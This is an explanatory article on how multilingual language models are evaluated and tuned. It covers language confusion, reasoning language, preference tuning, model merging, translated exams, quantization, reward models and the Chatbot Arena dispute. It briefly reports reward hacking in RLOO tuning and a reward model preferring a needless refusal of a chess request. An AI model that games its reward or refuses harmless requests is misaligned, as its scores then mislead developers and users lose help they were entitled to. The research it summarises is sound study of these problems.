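The benchmark cuts answers off at 100 tokens, so a model asked for a 500-word essay could pass even if it would have switched languages later. The limit also favors models whose tokenizers cut text into smaller pieces, because fewer words fit into 100 tokens and there are fewer chances for an error. This probably worked against Cohere, whose tokenizer is comparatively efficient.

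The word checks miss a lot, such as an English word in a German answer or a French word in an Arabic one. Marchisio and colleagues say that existing tools for detecting mixed languages word by word were not accurate enough, and that the best models' stray words were mostly English words in answers written in non-Latin scripts. They accepted missing some errors so that the ones they flagged were more likely to be real, which means the scores probably understate how often models mix languages.

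Cohere was also testing its own models, and one of them scored highest on cross-lingual requests. But the prompts are public and the scoring is automatic, so anyone can repeat the test. Cohere also reported that Command R did slightly worse than Mixtral on cross-lingual requests, and five repeated runs of Command R+ differed by less than half a point. Cohere may still have tuned the August updates with its own benchmark in mind, which could explain part of Command R's jump from 68.1 to 93.1.

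Researchers elsewhere have kept using the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that language confusion is a more fundamental measure than task performance in cross-lingual work, because an answer in the wrong language cannot be graded.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the answer, and either can be in the wrong language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore scores the two separately. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that some recent models do not consistently answer in the language of the prompt, and that most reason mainly in English. On questions about regional knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English 91 to 99 per cent of the time but answered in the user's language, while Qwen-3-235B-Thinking used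 the user's language for both throughout.

English reasoning followed by a Turkish answer may be good enough for someone who wants only the answer, but it is less useful to someone who needs to check the steps and can't read English. Forcing the model to reason in the user's language can reduce accuracy, though not in every language. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, adding an opening phrase that set the language made Qwen3.5-4B reason in the user's language nearly always, instead of almost never. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 66 per cent in Arabic but rose from 75 to 77 per cent in Bengali.

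Training can enforce the language too. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a reward for matching the user's language improved consistency in most languages but reduced accuracy, especially in those with little training text. Training can also overcorrect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models that had never reasoned in Greek learned to do so, but one then failed to reason in English on all 1,000 questions where the instructions told it to. Retraining on examples where the reasoning matched the question's language brought Greek to 98 per cent and English to 100. Most of these results come from open-weight models, several small, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

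### What else post-training passes on

A model can answer in Turkish and still write poor Turkish. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), which Ruder did not co-author, his colleagues Dang, Kreutzer and others studied how many languages preference tuning must include to improve a model's answers. They tuned the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of the untuned model in all 23 languages.

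Each preference pair contained one answer that the older Command model wrote in English and a program then translated, and one that Command R+ wrote directly in the target language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 per cent of the time, so the tuning mostly trained the model to avoid text that reads like a translation.

The team compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs, with RLOO, in which the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. With 50,000 prompts in English only, the RLOO version won 46.4 per cent of comparisons, lost 38.9 per cent and tied the rest. Spreading the same number of prompts over five languages raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent, and spreading them over all 23 raised it to 54.0 per cent. The five-language model also won 54.9 per cent of comparisons in the 18 languages left out of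 its prompts, which means much of what it learned carried over.

Training on 23 languages also improved English under RLOO. The model won 53.0 per cent of English comparisons with about 2,200 English prompts in the mix, against 47.5 per cent when trained on 50,000 English prompts only. Under DPO, the English win rate fell from 52.0 to 44.5 per cent, so multilingual training does not help English under every method. More data did not always help either, as RLOO on 230,000 prompts got worse after half a pass through the data, perhaps because of reward hacking.

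The open-ended test used only 200 prompts per language, all translated from English, and had no human raters. On summarisation, tuning on 23 languages did beat tuning on five, by 70.7 per cent to 65.1. The study is good evidence for using several languages in preference tuning, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

Training on synthetic data also passes on traits that nobody chose. Ruder co-wrote *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), which examines how a model picks up traits from the model that generated its training examples, and how developers can use this. Some desirable properties, such as a varied vocabulary, are easy to measure but hard to train for directly. A developer can instead generate several answers to each prompt, keep the one that scores best on the property, and train on those. Weaknesses should carry over in the same way. Command R+ generated many of Aya 23's training examples,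 so if Command R+ rarely used some way of speaking, Aya 23 would have had little chance to learn it from those examples.

Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in daily life and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. *AL-QASIDA* (2024), which Ruder co-authored, found that models understood dialects better than they wrote them, mainly because they tended not to use a dialect even when they could. According to *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), its tests cover eight national dialects and draw on encyclopaedia text, everyday phrases, tweets and song lyrics. A model has to reply to a prompt in dialect, write in a dialect when instructed in English, and translate.

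The language confusion benchmark covers only standard varieties, so it doesn't detect when a model fails to answer in the requested dialect. In the *Command A* report, the updated Command R+ passed the line check on 94.8 per cent of cross-lingual Arabic prompts, but its score for keeping to the requested dialect was only 1.9 when the prompt was in dialect and 6.1 when it was in English. Command A scored 24.2 and 33.5, ahead of GPT-4o's 15.8 and 24.7.

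### Merging specialists in Command A

Cohere built Command A by training six specialised versions of one model and combining them. One specialised in languages; the others covered code, mathematics, safety, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. The combination is a weighted average of their parameters:

merged model = w₁ · expert₁ + w₂ · expert₂ + … + w₆ · expert₆, where the weights add up to 1

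The company merged once after SFT and again after a second round of specialised training, then applied further SFT and preference tuning. Separate teams could work in parallel and choose the best method for their own area. But the weights add up to 1, so giving the multilingual expert more weight leaves less for the others. Cohere found that raising an expert's weight usually helped its own field, while the harm to other fields was harder to predict. The team chose the weights by trial, leaving out one expert at a time to see which ones clashed. It also mixed a little data from other fields into each expert's training to keep the experts compatible. Averaging takes little computing power, but the team tracked about 500 measures, so most of the effort went into testing each candidate.

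Cohere trained the multilingual expert on human-written examples, translations and, as with Aya Expanse, the best of several models' answers. Human evaluators found that these selected answers could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual datasets. Cohere also trained Command A on instructions that apply to a whole conversation, such as "Always respond in French".

Even so, Command A was slightly worse than the updated Command R+ at staying in the requested language, though much better at dialects. Its cross-lingual pass rate was 93.0 per cent, compared with 95.5 for Command R+ and 93.0 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Merging could have caused the drop, but so could the new pre-training data or the final polishing, and the overall scores don't show which. The gap is also small for this test, on which GPT-4o scored 92.4 in the 2024 paper and 88.9 in the Command A report.

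## Measuring quality outside English

Ruder co-wrote studies of three kinds of test that Cohere could use to measure how well a new model works in Turkish. A translated exam measures the model's knowledge. Turkish speakers can compare its answers with another model's, which measures quality as they judge it. A third model can do the comparing much more cheaply, but this measures only agreement with that judge. These results can differ a lot. A model might pass the exam and still write a thank-you note that sounds unnatural to Turkish speakers, and the automatic judge might not detect this.

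### Translated exams

The usual test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the Aya team also used. The questions come from English-language sources, and developers often machine-translate them to test other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects the results. Ruder is one of the paper's 24 authors, listed under his Meta affiliation.

One accounting question is about when a certain implied warranty arises under the US Uniform Commercial Code. Even in a flawless Turkish translation, it tests knowledge of American law. A good Turkish accountant could get it wrong, while a model trained on a lot of American law could get it right without any knowledge of doing business in Turkey. Another set of questions requires moral judgements by US standards.

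To find out how common such questions are, the team had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. A question was labelled culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers said it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. 792 questions, or 28 per cent, met this threshold. North America and Europe accounted for 84.9 per cent of the region labels, and Western culture accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels.

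The guidelines' definition was broad enough to count imperial units as regional knowledge and logical fallacies as cultural knowledge, although a Turkish student is far more likely to have studied fallacies than American warranties. MMLU's subjects also differ in size, so the 28 per cent figure is an average across subjects, not a share of the whole exam.

The team then released a version of the exam in 42 languages, with the sensitive questions marked in the annotated sample. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 languages, volunteers corrected some of them in 11, and 16 languages have only machine translations. For Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated exam overstates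 how well a model handles Yoruba.

The choice of questions also affects how models rank. The team ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, then on the sensitive questions and the rest separately. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. On the rest, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. In French, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the sensitive questions and Command R rose two.

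Culture may not explain all of this. The other questions make up 72 per cent of the sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. The humanities also account for 56 per cent of the sensitive questions but 10 per cent of the rest, while science and mathematics account for 3 per cent of the sensitive questions and 45 per cent of the rest. A model that is better at history than at physics would therefore move up the ranking on the sensitive questions, whatever it knew about other cultures. The Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to move up, which could be due to either cultural knowledge or the mix of subjects.

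### What speakers notice

Multiple-choice exams show little about how well a model writes, because each answer is only a letter. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) compared exam scores with speakers' judgements for models shrunk by quantization. All seven authors were at Cohere or its lab, and Ruder is listed last.

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, the 103 billion parameters of Command R+ take up about 206 gigabytes, while 4 bits each would bring this down to about 52. The simplest way to quantize a set of parameters to N bits is to divide them all by a common scale and round:

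scale = largest absolute value / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored value = round(original value / scale)

With 4 bits, the divisor in the first line is 7. If the parameters are 0.70, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.04, the scale is 0.1 and the stored values are 7, 3, −1 and 0. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0, so the smallest parameter has been rounded to zero. One very large value causes much more damage. If the set also contained 7.0, the scale would be 1 and the original four parameters would become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Better methods therefore use a separate scale for each small group of parameters, often 128 per group.

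The team quantized Command R+, Command R and both sizes of Aya 23 in several ways and ran automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics, translation and language confusion. The Aya tests covered up to 23 languages. For Command R+, speakers of five languages also compared the original model's answers with the quantized model's, without knowing which was which. The prompts were 150 difficult ones that Cohere had written to resemble real use and 150 easier ones from a public collection.

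In Japanese, the 4-bit model scored 1.7 per cent lower on average on the automatic tests, while human raters reported a 16.0 per cent drop on the difficult prompts. In French the figures were 0.3 and 16.6 per cent. The ratio between the two figures doesn't show how far the tests understated the damage, because they are on different scales. The first is a loss of test score, while the second comes from a win rate. In Japanese the win rate was 42.0 per cent, which is 16 per cent below the 50 per cent expected of two equally good models.

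The table gives the 4-bit model's win rates against the original, in per cent. GPT-4, a reward model and the speakers all judged the same answers.

| Language | Speakers, difficult prompts | Speakers, easier prompts | GPT-4, difficult prompts | Reward model, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.7 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Spanish | 47.7 | 49.3 | 41.7 | 51.0 |
| Japanese | 42.0 | 51.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
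| Korean | 47.7 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 42.2 |
| English | 46.3 | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |

With 150 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about eight points, so the Japanese result is borderline by itself. The average across the four non-English languages, 44.8 per cent, is stronger evidence that speakers noticed a real loss. In Japanese, GPT-4's ratings matched the speakers' almost exactly, so automatic evaluation could also detect the loss, although the reward model showed no difference. Standard tests missed the damage because they did not require long answers to difficult requests.

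Quantization lowered automatic test scores most in languages with non-Latin scripts. With the crudest 4-bit method, Command R+ lost 1.9 per cent on average in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and 0.7 per cent in five European languages. In the speakers' ratings, however, French did worst and Korean did as well as Spanish. Mathematics scores fell more than those for any other task. The 4-bit Command R lost 13.1 per cent of its mathematics score across five languages and 17.3 per cent in Chinese, but only 2.2 per cent in English. Translation scores changed little, and quantized models sometimes got better at answering in the requested language.

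*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) later tested Llama 3.3 70B with a different quantization method, which uses sample text to decide which parameters to store more precisely. Scores in other languages did not fall disproportionately when the sample was in English, and samples in other languages did not significantly help. But the study had no human raters, and the paper notes that they might have found a difference. Its results therefore do not contradict the main finding of Marchisio and colleagues.

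Measuring quality outside English matters most for people with little computing power. They are the most likely to need a quantized model, and they often speak languages that models handle badly and for which good tests are hardest to find.

### Automatic judges

A developer tuning a model in several languages needs a reward model that can recognise a good answer in each of them. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a study Ruder worked on while at Cohere, tested whether reward models can do this. Each test item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model passes if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark has about 2,870 items in each of 23 languages, covering chat, safety and reasoning, plus 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese.

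The chat, safety and reasoning items come from an English benchmark. The team translated them with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that made no sense in other languages, such as a request for words that rhyme with *moon*.

The drop in accuracy from English depended on the type of reward model. General language models prompted to compare two answers lost 3 per cent on average and 6 per cent at most. Models trained specifically to give scores, the type Cohere used for Command A, lost more than 8 per cent on average and more than 13 at worst. Models tuned with direct preference optimisation, whose own probabilities serve as scores, did about as badly. Across all the reward models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7 per cent, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8.

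The ten best models lost the least on reasoning, an average of 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for chat and safety. Aya Expanse 32B lost no more than 3.2 points in any category, while Command R+ lost 9.6 on safety. One Indonesian item is a request for the best way to destroy an opponent at chess. One answer gives chess tips, and the other is a refusal on the grounds that hurting people is unethical. A native speaker preferred one answer, and a reward model scored the other higher.

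In preference tuning, such mistakes become training data. If a reward model is right 80 per cent of the time in English and 72 per cent in Turkish, it will mislabel 10,000 of every 50,000 English pairs and 14,000 of every 50,000 Turkish pairs. Each mislabelled pair trains the language model to write the worse answer.

The real effect could be smaller or larger. Part of the gap comes from the translations, since replacing a weaker translation program with Google's raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Gureja and colleagues did not tune any models, and they cite earlier work in English where better reward models did not always produce better language models. Their results also do not include the reward model Cohere used for its own tuning.

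Ruder returned to this question at Meta in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), on which he and Chenxi Whitehouse share first authorship. The team collected human ratings of 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. They wrote prompts with blanks for local details, and native speakers translated the prompts and filled in the blanks. One is about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering in a given country. Raters from the relevant region graded each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local manners or knowledge of local facts, depending on the prompt. Agreement between raters was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

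Automatic judges did better when they saw both answers at once. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted which answer people had graded higher, or that the two had tied, 59 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when it graded each answer separately. The team then trained smaller judges with a reward of 1 point for each correct grade, half a point for each grade that was off by one, and 1 point for ranking the two answers in the right order. If people gave the answers 4 and 2 and the judge gave them 5 and 2, it earned 2.5 points out of 3. The best of these judges reached 63 per cent. But accuracy varied widely by language, and one small judge scored 82 per cent in Turkish and 38 per cent in Bengali.

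The team also used that small judge as a reward model to tune Qwen3-4B. Across ten languages, the average grade from another of their trained judges rose from 3.36 to 4.22, a gain of 25.6 per cent. The average grade from human raters rose from 3.31 to 3.67, a gain of 10.9 per cent. Human raters preferred the untuned model's answer in 35 per cent of comparisons, against under 10 per cent for the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automatic judges reward an exaggerated version of how native speakers write.

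Tuning improved the model, but the judge's scores showed more than twice the improvement that people's ratings did, and they missed most of the cases in which people thought the answer had got worse. The win rates for Aya Expanse also came from an automatic judge, so they may be too high, though MENLO did not test that model.

### Chatbot Arena

Ruder cited a different kind of evidence in April 2024, when he announced in *Command R+* that the model of that name was the top open-weights model on Chatbot Arena. On this public website, people enter any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Cohere also used for its reward model. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that the model ranked sixth overall, ahead of one version of GPT-4.

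Ruder argued that older benchmarks consisted mostly of classification tasks and could no longer distinguish between the latest models. He considered the Arena the closest thing to a test of realistic use, though he named flaws in it. A month later, he described a "benchmark crisis" in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*. Developers relied on a handful of tests, such as MMLU for knowledge and GSM8k for school mathematics, and some recent models had overfitted to GSM8k, so their scores overstated their ability to solve new problems.

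He also argued for testing models on one's own task. A Turkish insurer, for instance, could collect a few hundred real customer questions and have its staff compare several models' answers. No developer could have trained on those questions, and the result would apply directly to the insurer's work. However, the test would be little help in judging the models for other uses, and a small firm may not have the staff to run it.

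A year later, researchers at Cohere's lab and several universities published a critique of the Arena. Ruder was not among them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and release only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it launched Llama 4.

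The highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but they would not correct for a version that suits the Arena's voters better than it suits other users.

The large companies also received far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. That test uses the same kind of prompts as the Arena, so the gain is not evidence that the model improved at anything else.

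The team discloses that it had a stake in the matter. Cohere and its lab had entered several Command and Aya models, and the study began after the team noticed that Aya Expanse seemed to appear less often than proprietary models. The team also submitted private versions of its own to measure the advantage.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of the paper's numbers. It puts the share of open models at 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it attributes to the paper. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9 per cent) separately from models with open weights only (29.7 per cent), for a total of 38.6 per cent. LMArena also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score, because the numbers behind the claim did not come from the Arena. It says it shows the best models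 more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

On private testing, the company replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this does not address the main point, since developers can still test dozens of versions and drop the weaker ones without the public seeing their scores. The objection is sound, whatever the exact size of the advantage developers gain. According to The Decoder, the company said it was considering some of the paper's recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models users see.

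### What developers publish

Even good tests help outsiders only if developers publish the results. The October 2026 audit that praised the Aya family's transparency also found that only four of the 23 model releases it covered reported safety tests in several languages. English results cannot substitute for these tests, because safety varies by language even within one model, as it did in Aya 23.
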